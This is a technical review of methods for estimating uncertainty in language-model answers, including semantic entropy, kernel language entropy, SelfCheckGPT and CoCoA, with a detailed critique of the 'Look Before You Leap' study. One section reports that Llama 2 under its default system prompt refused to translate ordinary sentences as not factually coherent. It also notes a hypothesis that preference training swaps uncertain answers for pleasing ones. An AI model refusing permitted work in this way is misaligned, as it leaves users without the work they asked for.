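In their experiments, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the method of summarizing the similarities, and the probability of entailment worked better than the absence of contradiction. They suspect this is because poor answers often don't contradict each other. When asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". A score based on contradiction rated the model as fairly certain, but one based on entailment did not.

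### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning, then measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised the calculation. It has three steps after sampling:

1. A classifier judges whether one answer entails another, and then the reverse. It reads both answers together with the question, because "1932" alone isn't a statement. Two answers share a meaning only if each entails the other.
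2. The program takes the samples one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If it finds no match, it starts a new group.
3. The program estimates the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* and computes the entropy:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

Texts A and B form one group with four samples, and text C forms another with one. Using the groups' shares, 0.8 and 0.2, as probabilities gives an entropy of 0.50. Without grouping, the three texts have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the entropy is 1.05, so about half of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in wording.

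Discrete semantic entropy, which counts samples, uses only the text of the answers, while other versions use the probabilities that the model assigned to the texts. Suppose the model assigned 0.30 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.10 to C. The group containing A and B then totals 0.50, and the group containing C totals 0.10. Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.83 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.45. Farquhar and colleagues also divide by the sum, but they first average each text's log-probability over its tokens, since otherwise long answers would have very low probabilities. The original estimator in Kuhn and colleagues averages −log *P*(*c*) over the groups with equal weight. The result here is 1.50, because the group with one unlikely sample counts as much as the group with four. Farquhar and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy performed about as well as their version with probabilities.

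The entailment judgements are sometimes wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, the classifier was right about 92.7% of the time on one dataset of questions and 95.5% on another. Even correct judgements can separate answers that should be grouped together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

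If VR uses a distance of 0 within a group and 1 between groups, both VR and discrete semantic entropy depend only on the group sizes. Five samples have seven possible combinations of group sizes, and both scores rank these in the same order, so they have the same AUROC on any dataset. With ten samples, the two scores can disagree because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. Two groups of five have a VR of 0.56 and an entropy of 0.69, while groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have a lower VR, 0.53, and a higher entropy, 0.94.

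### What grouping discards

Suppose sample C were "The bridge opened in the early 1930s". The answer "1932" entails sample C, but sample C doesn't entail "1932", so it still forms its own group. If the entailment probabilities are 0.95 in one direction and 0.25 in the other, their average is 0.60, compared with 0.10 for 1923. The table shows which scores change as a result.

| Score | Odd sample: "1923" | Odd sample: "early 1930s" |
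|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 2 | 2 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eigenvalue score | 1.71 | 1.18 |
| VR with entailment | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| SNNE, scale 1 | −2.36 | −2.48 |

The eigenvalue score, also from Lin and colleagues, is a continuous version of the number of groups. It is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of the matrix formed by dividing each similarity *w_ij* by the square root of *D_i D_j*. If all similarities are 1 within groups and 0 between them, the score equals the number of groups.

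Grouping also fails when every sample forms its own group. Discrete semantic entropy is then log *N*, whatever the samples contain. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that longer answers make this more common. On a set of questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, average answer length and the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.83.

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house". They conclude that a score should be lower when the groups are similar. That helps when similar answers can all be acceptable, as with "1932" and "early 1930s". But "1932" and "1923" also look similar, and strict grouping handles that case better because it counts the disagreement in full.

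### Kernel language entropy

Kernel language entropy applies the entropy formula to the similarity matrix itself. The matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and the program scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1. The eigenvalues λ then also sum to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities:

$$\text{KLE}=-\sum_k \lambda_k\log\lambda_k$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. The simplest matrix to work out by hand is the table of similarities divided by *N*. If the similarities are 1 within groups and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues for the bridge are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy equals the discrete semantic entropy. With the entailment values, the eigenvalues are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy rises to 0.59.

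Nikitin and colleagues build the matrix from a network of entailment links. One of their choices is the heat kernel, *e*^(−*tL*), where *L* is the matrix of degrees minus the matrix of similarities. It spreads similarity along the links, so two answers can count as related through a third. The setting *t* controls how far similarity spreads. If *t* is too large, the entropy quickly falls to zero as the answers become linked.

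Kernel language entropy is more closely related to VR than it looks. Replacing the entropy with 1 − Σλ² and using the simple matrix above gives Rao's *Q* with the distance 1 − *w*². Like VR, kernel language entropy can also rank answers in the wrong order when the similarity function is coarse. In the earlier comparison of the bridge and the tunnel, the sentences with different years had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the five correct paraphrases about the tunnel had an average similarity of 0.85. If every pair of paraphrases has that average value, kernel language entropy is 0.04 for the wrong answer and 0.53 for the right one, so the right answer is scored as more uncertain.

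### SNNE, a score based on near neighbours

Nguyen and colleagues propose semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), which they designed to be less sensitive to a single odd answer:

$$\text{SNNE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{w_{ij}/\tau}$$

For each sample, the inner sum gives extra weight to the answers most similar to that sample, and the scale parameter τ sets how much. The score is usually negative, but a higher value still means more uncertainty.

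Multiplying SNNE + log *N* by −τ converts the score back to the scale of the similarities. When τ is large, *e*^(*w*/τ) is close to 1 + *w*/τ, and the converted score approaches the plain mean of the similarities. For the bridge, that mean is 0.70, and the converted score is 0.75 at τ = 1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1, where the closest matches dominate.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a small τ as keeping only the closest match. But the inner sum includes *j* = *i*, so every answer's closest match is itself, and the converted score approaches 1 on every question as τ shrinks. The remaining differences between questions come from how many exact copies each answer has. If the sum left out *j* = *i*, the limit would be the mean similarity to the closest other answer, which is 0.82 in the example.

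At the default, τ = 1, the weights *e^w* only range from 1 to 2.7, so SNNE stays fairly close to an average. The authors found that the choice of τ hardly mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B on question answering, the AUROC was between 0.830 and 0.832 for all four values they tried, from 0.1 to 100. They also prove that SNNE reduces to discrete semantic entropy when the similarity function makes the inner sum equal to the share of samples in the answer's group.

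### SelfCheckGPT and long answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the samples with the served answer, as VRO does, but scores each sentence of that answer separately. Manakul, Liusie and Gales generated the served answer at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. In one version, a language model reads each sample and replies whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the score is the average over the samples. The served sentence about the bridge would score 0.2, because one sample in five does not support it.

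Another version uses BERTScore, a similarity computed from vectors for the individual tokens. It finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being checked, then subtracts the average similarity from 1. Other versions generate multiple-choice questions from the sentence being checked and test whether the samples lead to the same answers, or estimate how likely the sentence's words are from their frequencies in the samples.

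Scoring by sentence reduces dilution because a wrong sentence is no longer scored together with nineteen correct ones, but averaging the sentence scores over the whole answer would bring the dilution back. Scoring by sentence also doesn't make the comparison more sensitive to small factual differences. The closest match for "The bridge opened in 1932" may well be "The bridge opened in 1923", and BERTScore could rate the two as nearly the same.

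An NLI version uses the probability of contradiction instead of overall resemblance. Manakul and colleagues calculate this probability from the classifier's scores for entailment and contradiction, leaving out the neutral class. This can mislead when a sample doesn't mention the fact. For example, if the classifier assigns 2% to entailment, 94% to neutral and 4% to contradiction, the formula returns a contradiction probability of 0.67.

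*LUQ* (2024) proposes a score for long texts that averages entailment over pairs of samples. It describes the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT as mainly a measure of confidence, because that method compares only one answer with the samples. SelfCheckGPT and LUQ therefore differ in much the same way as VRO and VR.

Farquhar and colleagues split long answers into factual claims instead of sentences. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the program computes semantic entropy over those answers and the claim. When a model regenerates a biography sentence by sentence, one version may discuss the person's family where another discusses their career. Neither is wrong, but the sentences don't entail each other. Asking questions about each claim avoids this problem.

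### Uncertainty as expected loss

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, offer a principle for choosing among these scores. Let ℓ(*y₀*, *y*) be the loss from serving *y₀* when the true answer is *y*. The truth is unknown, so the program treats each sample as a possible truth and averages:

$$R(y_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,\ell(y_0,y)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(y_0,y_i)$$

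Here *p* is the model's distribution over answers. The average on the right is VRO, with the loss as its distance function. Other scores follow from other assumptions about the loss and about what the system returns.

| What the system serves | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed text | 1 unless the texts are identical | 1 minus the text's probability |
| A fixed answer | Any distance *d* | VRO |
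| A randomly chosen sample | Any distance *d* | Rao's *Q* |
| The most common category | 1 for a wrong category | Freeman's variation ratio |
| The best single number | Squared error | Variance |
| A probability for each meaning | −log of the true meaning's probability | Semantic entropy |

VRO therefore suits a system that serves one fixed answer, while Rao's *Q* and VR suit one that returns a random sample. This agrees with the tests in *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), where comparing the samples with the served answer reliably worked better than averaging over all pairs.

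In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim et al. (2025) use the same average, the expected loss, both to choose an output and to decide when to withhold one. Their version also includes uncertainty about the model's parameters.

### The distance function defines what counts as an error

If VRO is an expected loss, its distance function measures how bad each mistake would be. If every wrong year has a loss of 1, answering "1932" for the bridge has an expected loss of 0.2. If the loss is instead the error in years, the expected loss is 9/5, or 1.8 years. Changing the odd sample from 1923 to 1832 would leave the expected loss at 0.2 under the first definition but raise it to 20 years under the second. A quiz would need the first definition, while a rough estimate of the bridge's age could use the second.

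Using a cosine distance of 0.02 between the two years as the loss assumes that the wrong year is a fiftieth as bad as a completely different answer. Few people who ask for the year would accept that. For a program, the natural loss is whether it returns the wrong results, and it can do so even when its source code is similar to that of a correct program.

Semantic entropy assumes that every difference in meaning matters. Wang and Holmes give a counterexample in which a model is certain of an answer and knows many facts that each justify it, but includes different facts in each response. Few of the responses entail each other, so semantic entropy is as high as if the model didn't know the answer, although a loss computed only on the answer would be zero.

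The account also doesn't supply the loss, so someone still has to write a function that detects the errors that matter. This is hard, so people often use a general-purpose similarity measure instead. Wang and Holmes add that a score derived this way is not guaranteed to beat a rule of thumb, particularly when the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

### CoCoA

CoCoA multiplies VRO by a single-pass measure of how unlikely the served text was:

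$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}=u(y_0)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-s(y_0,y_i)\bigr)$$

Here *s* is a similarity between 0 and 1, and *u*(*y₀*) can be 1 − *p*(*y₀*) or −log *p*(*y₀*). The served text A has probability 0.30, so −log *p*(A) is 1.20. With the entailment values, VRO is 0.20 and CoCoA is 0.24.

Each factor can offset errors in the other. The probability of A is low partly because the model might have written B, which means the same. If all the samples agree on the year and the similarity function rates them as similar, the second factor is close to zero and cancels the effect of the unlikely wording. Conversely, if harmless differences among the samples raise the score, a high probability for the served text lowers it.

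Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues present the product as an expected loss in which the penalty for a mistake is *u*(*y₀*) times the dissimilarity. This stretches the idea of a loss, because the harm a wrong year does to a user doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write the sentence. The product is better seen as a practical combination of two warning signs. It also has the faults of its similarity function.

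CoCoA needs token probabilities, which some services don't provide. CoCoA Light, a variant that takes less computation, uses a small model trained to predict the second factor from the language model's internal representation of the answer. Once the small model is trained, CoCoA Light needs no samples, but it needs access to that representation.

### Samples show the model's beliefs, not the truth

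The expected loss is an average over the model's distribution, so it is only as reliable as that distribution. Wang and Holmes call a model calibrated when the expected loss matches the actual loss on average. If a model is calibrated, one in five served answers should be wrong among all questions where VRO with a year-only distance is 0.2. The answer about the bridge could be one of those errors even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

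Temperature complicates this reading. In the earlier two-token example, the expected loss of answering "1932" triples when the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, even though the model and the answer stay the same. The expected loss can match the true error rate at no more than one temperature.

If there is a single true answer, a high score guarantees that the model's outputs are, on average, far from it. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) considers the answer with the smallest average distance to the outputs. The true answer's average distance can't be smaller than that minimum, so it must be large whenever the minimum is. For the bridge, with the year-only distance, the minimum is 0.2 and the average distance to the true year is 0.8. The guarantee applies to the average output, not the served one.

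A low score carries no such guarantee. If all five samples had been "1932", the minimum would be 0 and the average distance to the truth would be 1. Many of these methods assume that consistent answers indicate confidence, an assumption named in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025). To catch mistakes that one model repeats, *Uncovering Confident Failures* also compares the model's answers with those of other models of similar size, which may not make the same mistakes.

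## The comparison of twelve measures on language and code tasks

*Look Before You Leap* extended the variation ratio to language models and is also an early source for the claim that these scores miss subtle errors. Huang and colleagues first posted the study in 2023, revised it in January 2025, and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* that year.

The models tested changed between versions of the paper. The first version covers GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5 (2022) and LLaMA (2023) on language tasks, and GPT-3.5 and three small open models from 2022 and 2023 (CodeGen, InCoder and SantaCoder) on code tasks. A revised draft added Llama 2 and Code Llama (both 2023), and the published version includes Gemma 2 and GPT-4o (both 2024). All of these models are several generations old by the end of 2026, so the study is better evidence of how the measures compare than of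 how well they work on a current model.

### Six datasets and three families of measures

The study uses four language datasets and two sets of Python problems.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Items for closed models | Task-specific comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli5-Category | Questions from Reddit | 5,411 | 100 | F1 |
| Wiki-QA | Search questions with Wikipedia summaries as answers | 243 | 100 | F1 |
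| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarising news articles | 11,490 | 100 | ROUGE-L |
| WMT 2014 | Translating French into English | 3,003 | 100 | BLEU |
| HumanEval | Writing short functions | 164 | 40 | CodeBLEU |
| MBPP | Entry-level programming problems | 500 | 125 | CodeBLEU |

Outsiders can reach the closed models only through a company's interface. One request could take 20 seconds, and the researchers estimated that the full news dataset would need nearly 575 hours, so they drew random subsets for these models. The smallest subset, 40 HumanEval problems, matters a good deal.

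Four of the twelve measures are the single-pass ones, the maximum and average of surprise and entropy. Two are VR and VRO, computed from five samples at temperature 0.7. The other six come from a perturbation method of the authors' own, which changes one token of an answer on purpose instead of leaving the variation to chance. It works as follows:

1. The program generates an answer and records the entropy at each token.
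2. It picks one position in the answer.
3. It replaces the token there with other tokens that the model rated as likely, and lets the model continue from each replacement.
4. It computes VR or VRO over the resulting texts.

The token to replace can be the one with the highest entropy, the lowest entropy, or the largest rise in entropy from the previous token. For example, if an answer's four tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.05, these rules select the third, fourth and second tokens, respectively. Each rule is used with two scores, which makes six measures. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of how long the Roman Empire lasted, where replacing the word "over" can produce "lasted for centuries", a quite different answer. The five-token limit in the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 interfaces restricted the perturbation method to five texts, so they also used five samples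 for ordinary sampling to keep the comparison fair.

Each measure that compares texts is computed twice, once with the cosine distance between embeddings and once with a distance suited to the task. The embeddings come from all-mpnet-base-v2 for language and CodeBERT for programs. For questions, the task-specific distance uses F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the first answer's words that appear in the second and the share of the second's that appear in the first. This gives 20 scores for each combination of model and dataset.

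### Language tasks: sampling leads, with modest correlations

In the published version, a sample-based measure has the strongest correlation with answer quality in 21 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. VRO leads in 12 and VR in nine. If all twelve measures were equally good, these two would together lead in about five combinations, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. However, most of the 21 correlations are weaker than 0.6, the level at which a straight line through the scores accounts for only 36% of the variation in quality.

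The table shows the first version's correlations for the older models, averaged over the four language datasets. More negative correlations are better.

| Model | VR, cosine | VRO, cosine | VRO, task-specific | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.41 | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | −0.36 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| GPT-3 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

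VRO with cosine distance beat VR with cosine distance on every dataset for every model here, but the gap was 0.29 for LLaMA and only 0.02 for GPT-3.5. Comparing samples with the served answer therefore helped most with the weaker models. VRO was the best of the twelve measures in 12 of the 16 combinations, and all four exceptions involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The advantage of sampling over average entropy also narrowed, from 0.58 for GPT-2 to 0.13 for GPT-3.5.

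Huang and colleagues suggest that the closed models have weaker correlations because they perform better, which leaves subtler errors to find. The drop from LLaMA to GPT-3.5 is too large for chance to explain, even with 100 items per dataset. But a correlation can fall without any change in how well the score responds to errors. Suppose that the uncertainty score is the negative of quality plus random noise. With *σ_q* for the spread of quality and *σ_e* for the spread of the noise, the correlation is:

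$$r=-\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If the two spreads are equal, *r* is −0.71. If a better model's answers vary half as much in quality and the noise stays the same, *r* weakens to −0.45, even though the score responds to a given loss of quality exactly as before. A model whose answers are more uniformly good could therefore produce the pattern in the table even if subtle errors were not especially hard to detect.

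**Cosine distance against word overlap.** On language tasks, cosine distance gives stronger correlations than word overlap, by 0.137 on average in the published version. In the first version, the advantage was 0.189 for sampling and 0.093 for perturbation, and the only exceptions among the sample-based scores were VR and VRO for GPT-3's translations, where BLEU did better. Word overlap is weakest for GPT-3.5, with an average VRO correlation of only −0.09. However, the answers were also graded with an embedding distance, so part of cosine distance's advantage may come from using the same kind of measure for both the scores and the grades.

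Perturbation mostly worked better when it changed a token at a point of high entropy, or where entropy jumps, than at a point of low entropy, but its results were erratic. When GPT-2 and LLaMA summarised news, several perturbation measures had positive correlations with summary quality, as high as 0.44, so summaries with higher uncertainty scores tended to be better. VRO from ordinary sampling had correlations of −0.51 and −0.52 for the same two models on the same task. After looking at individual cases, Huang and colleagues attributed the reversal to the length of the articles. The models may not have identified the task as summarisation, and they produced similar text whichever token the program replaced, so poor summaries had low uncertainty scores. On GPT-3.5's translations, by contrast, perturbation at the point of highest entropy had a correlation of −0.48, much stronger than the −0.28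 for VRO from sampling.

### What a system prompt did to Llama 2

The largest effect in the study came from a change unrelated to the measures. Llama 2's chat version did badly at first, which surprised the researchers because it was newer than LLaMA. They had used the system prompt recommended by Llama 2's developers, a standing instruction that begins by telling the model to be helpful, respectful and honest. When they read some of the translations, they found that Llama 2 sometimes refused to translate a sentence on the grounds that it was not factually coherent, and sometimes translated the fixed example in the prompt instead of the new sentence. Many other responses opened with thanks for the user's kind instructions.

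Removing the system prompt strengthened the best correlation on translation from −0.190 to −0.746. Across the four language tasks, it strengthened the best correlation by 0.272 on average.

Each of the three faults can break the link between variation and error. If every sample translates the same example, or every sample is a refusal, the samples agree but are all wrong. An identical polite opening in every sample dilutes any difference between the translations that follow. The prompt also changed the answers whose quality the researchers were trying to predict, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prompt's effect on the uncertainty scores. It does show that a weak correlation may be due more to the prompt than to VR or its distance function. A difference of 0.556 between two prompts for one model is about four times the average difference between cosine and task-specific distances.

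Huang and colleagues raise the broader possibility that training on human preferences replaces uncertain answers with ones that people like to read. If so, the variation would disappear before any distance function could measure it. They leave the idea for future work, and the Llama 2 experiment can't settle it because both conditions used the same chat model.

### A repeated error and a harmless difference

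The case studies include failures in both directions. In the published version, Gemma 2 repeatedly gives a wrong summary, so its samples are close together and the uncertainty score is low. In an earlier case, GPT-2 responded to the Reddit question "Why do scientists research commonly known stuff?" by writing about things that people have in common, such as DNA, genes and ears. The text stayed on that subject when the program perturbed it, and the score was again low although the answer had nothing to do with the question.

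In the opposite case, GPT-3.5's summaries of the park fire agreed on the key facts but had a high uncertainty score because they added different details, such as the park's owner and intended use.

A more sensitive distance function wouldn't help with Gemma 2's summary, because the samples repeat the same error. In the park example, it could make the result worse by giving more weight to the extra details. A function that ignores compatible additions and responds to contradictions would help there. Neither case fits the coarse-distance explanation, in which the samples disagree about a fact but the distance function barely reflects the difference.

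Huang and colleagues propose separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The published results section reverses the usual meanings, using "aleatoric" for lack of knowledge and "epistemic" for inherent variability, so anyone comparing its discussion with other work must swap the two terms.

### Code tasks: CodeBLEU's advantage depends on the dataset

The later versions count a program as correct only if it passes every test, and they report AUROC. The table gives the values for VRO from the revised draft.

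| Model | HumanEval, cosine | HumanEval, CodeBLEU | MBPP, cosine | MBPP, CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.586 | 0.705 |
| InCoder | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.665 | 0.695 |
| SantaCoder | 0.843 | 0.710 | 0.631 | 0.817 |
| Code Llama | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.603 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.561 | 0.576 |

Sampling was again the best of the three families overall. The single-pass measures were especially poor on MBPP, where all four scored below 0.5 for CodeGen, InCoder and Code Llama, which is worse than guessing. Perturbation was weaker on code than on language. Perturbation measures filled 23 of the 60 top-three places on language tasks and 8 of the 30 on code tasks. Random rankings would give them about half, since six of the twelve measures use perturbation.

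Huang and colleagues conclude that CodeBLEU does better than cosine distance on code, the reverse of their finding for language. CodeBLEU was the better choice in 20 of the 23 top-three results that involved a distance function. The individual scores are less consistent. On MBPP, CodeBLEU raises the average AUROC across the five models by about 0.09 for VRO and 0.10 for VR. On HumanEval, it raises the average for VR by only 0.03 and lowers it for VRO by 0.03, and cosine distance gives the better VRO for three of the five models. Both datasets contain short Python problems, and the encoder and formula are the same, so the coarseness of a distance function must depend on the programs as well as the function.

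One result also changed greatly between drafts. For CodeGen on HumanEval, the first version reported a Pearson correlation of −0.094 for VRO with cosine distance, while the revised draft reported an AUROC of 0.821. The two statistics measure different things, and the drafts defined quality differently, but a gap this wide is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

### The experiment on subtle errors

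GPT-3.5 was the hardest model to check. No measure had an AUROC above 0.667 on HumanEval or 0.628 on MBPP. All its programs had valid syntax and many passed at least one test, so Huang and colleagues suspected that its mistakes were too subtle for the measures to detect. They tested this on the other models by filtering the programs in two ways.

Half of the quality score *Q* depends on whether a program runs and half on its test results. A program that doesn't run scores below 0.5, one that runs scores at least 0.5, and one that passes every test scores 1.

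| Setting | Right programs kept | Wrong programs kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | All that pass every test | Those with *Q* of at least 0.5, which run but fail a test |
| B | The same ones | Those with *Q* below 0.5, which don't run |

For each model, the researchers took the best AUROC that any of the measures achieved in each setting. In the revised draft, this was on average 0.12 higher in setting B, and CodeGen had the largest gain, 0.183. Only SantaCoder on HumanEval fell, from 0.878 to 0.843. The researchers suggest that SantaCoder wrote code with invalid syntax so often that its partly correct programs stood out. In the published version, removing the partly correct code raises the AUROC by 0.095 on average.

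This is good evidence that code that doesn't run is easier to detect than code that runs and gives wrong results. It is weaker evidence about small errors, because the filter separates programs by whether they run. A program that runs but fails every test has a *Q* of exactly 0.5, so it counts as partly correct and stays in setting A with a program that fails one test in ten. Testing whether detection gets harder as errors get smaller would require sorting the running programs by how many tests they fail.

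The result is also not specific to VR, because it takes the best of all the measures. A single-pass score might win in one setting and VRO in the other. The gain could then come from the entropy of the tokens in garbled code, which involves no distance function. An experiment on the coarse-distance explanation would keep VR fixed, change only its distance function, and test whether the gap between the settings closes.

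### Can subtle errors explain GPT-3.5?

The two settings also allow a rough check on how much of GPT-3.5's poor result the kind of error could explain. For any one measure, the AUROC is an average over the wrong programs. If *s* is the share of wrong programs that don't run, and AUROC_A and AUROC_B are the values in the two settings, then:

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_A+s\,\text{AUROC}_B$$

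GPT-3.5 has no programs that fail to run, so its *s* is 0. Another model gains *s* times the difference between the settings, which is at most 0.12 using the draft's average. In the same draft, the four open models' best AUROCs average 0.80 on HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP, which are 0.14 and 0.10 higher than GPT-3.5's. The kind of error can't account for all of the HumanEval gap. It could account for the MBPP gap only if almost nine in ten of the open models' errors were programs that didn't run, and even that wouldn't be enough with the published difference of 0.095. The calculation is approximate because the best measure can differ between settings, but it suggests that something besides invalid syntax separates GPT-3.5 from the other models.

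The published version adds a count of partial errors. GPT-3.5's rate is 40.4%, against comparison figures of 27.3% and 32.4%. This fits the hypothesis, but the difference is only 8 to 13 percentage points. GPT-3.5 also differs from the other models in many ways, including its training and the number of problems it received.

The last piece of evidence is the gap between average distances for closed models' programs, which are 0.009 with cosine distance and 0.374 with CodeBLEU. This gap doesn't by itself show that cosine distance ranks programs worse. In the draft's results for GPT-3.5, the model that was supposed to show the problem, the average AUROC over VR and VRO on both datasets is 0.60 with both cosine distance and CodeBLEU. CodeBLEU is ahead in two of the four comparisons and behind in the other two, although its average distance is some forty times as large.

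CodeBLEU may also be too coarse. If so, the figures for cosine distance and CodeBLEU would have the same fault, and comparing them couldn't reveal it.

### How much forty problems can show

An AUROC is a share of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong output, so readers can infer the number of each from the reported values. GPT-4o's AUROCs on HumanEval are all multiples of 1/175. Forty programs give 175 pairs only when split into 5 and 35, so the values fit five failures and 35 successes. GPT-3.5's HumanEval values in the revised draft are all multiples of 1/300 after rounding, which fits ten failures and 30 successes.

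With five failures, each one takes part in a fifth of the pairs. Moving a single failed program from the bottom of the uncertainty ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.2, more than most of the differences that the study discusses. If a score ranked the programs at random, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{5+35+1}{12\times 5\times 35}}\approx 0.14$$

About one random ranking in three would then fall below 0.36 or above 0.64. With 10 failures and 30 successes, the standard deviation is 0.11.

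GPT-3.5's best HumanEval result, 0.667, is the highest of 20 scores and about one and a half standard deviations above guessing. The best of 20 independent random rankings would average about 0.70, or somewhat less if the rankings were related, as these scores are. HumanEval therefore gives little evidence that any measure detected GPT-3.5's errors. It also gives little evidence that the errors are undetectable, because the 95% interval around 0.667 runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.86, which includes the best result of every open model. The 125 MBPP problems give a steadier estimate, and the low value there is better evidence that GPT-3.5 was hard to check with these measures.

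A later result makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5's mistakes are inherently hard to detect. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) ran sampled programs on the same inputs and scored how often their results differed. This score had an AUROC of 0.844 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The figure isn't directly comparable with 0.667, because they used ten samples and a harder set of problems, LiveCodeBench, on which GPT-3.5's first program was right only 31% of the time.

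Two of the original researchers, Yuheng Huang and Lei Ma, have since begun running the programs as well. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, gives the example of two functions, FindMax and FindMin, that return the largest and smallest numbers in a list. Their text is almost identical except for the direction of one comparison sign, and CodeBERT, the encoder used to compute the cosine distances in *Look Before You Leap*, places them in the same tight cluster.

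## Later comparisons on language tasks

Sample-based measures performed best in most of the combinations of model and dataset that Huang and colleagues tested, but four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't show that they are better in general. Scores that resemble VR do well on some tests of short factual answers and on long encyclopedic answers. They do worse than single-pass measures on several other question-answering tests. When answers should be based on a supplied document, they can rank outputs in reverse, rating unsupported answers as more reliable than supported ones.

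The earlier LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues is relevant here mainly because two of the newer studies use its software. The software produces the answers, token probabilities, samples and similarity matrices once per question and passes them to every measure, so that differences in implementation don't distort the comparison.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on one small model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets. All three papers report AUROC.

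| Comparison | Models | Language tasks | Samples | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Questions, school maths | 5 (10 for CoCoA) | 0.7 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Short and long answers, supplied documents, invented entities | 10 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B | Questions, summaries, maths, science | 5 | 1 |

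In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to sampling. They tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions, school maths and programming problems, and compared the methods on seven metrics. The eigenvalue score and the degree-matrix score performed best overall. The degree-matrix score is VR multiplied by a constant. Results also depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, so these two scores may not be the best on any particular task.

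### Short answers

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared mean pairwise similarity, which is 1 − VR, with the probability of the whole answer, usually called maximum sequence probability (MSP). As an uncertainty score, MSP is the sum of the surprises of all the tokens. MSP scored higher on both datasets where they tested the two measures, with 0.836 against 0.758 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and 0.841 against 0.793 on TriviaQA.

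However, the two scores were tested on different sets of answers. On SQuAD, 17% of answers were wrong in the sampling test and 11% in the MSP test. On TriviaQA, the shares were 49% and 39%. An equally good score can have a lower AUROC on a set with more borderline errors, so the difference in answers may explain some of the gap.

Li and colleagues tested the same model on TriviaQA and found almost no gap between single-pass and sampling measures. Their single-pass measure, perplexity, ranks answers exactly as the average surprise does. It had an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.845 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT and 0.825 for lexical similarity, which is VR with a distance based on shared words.

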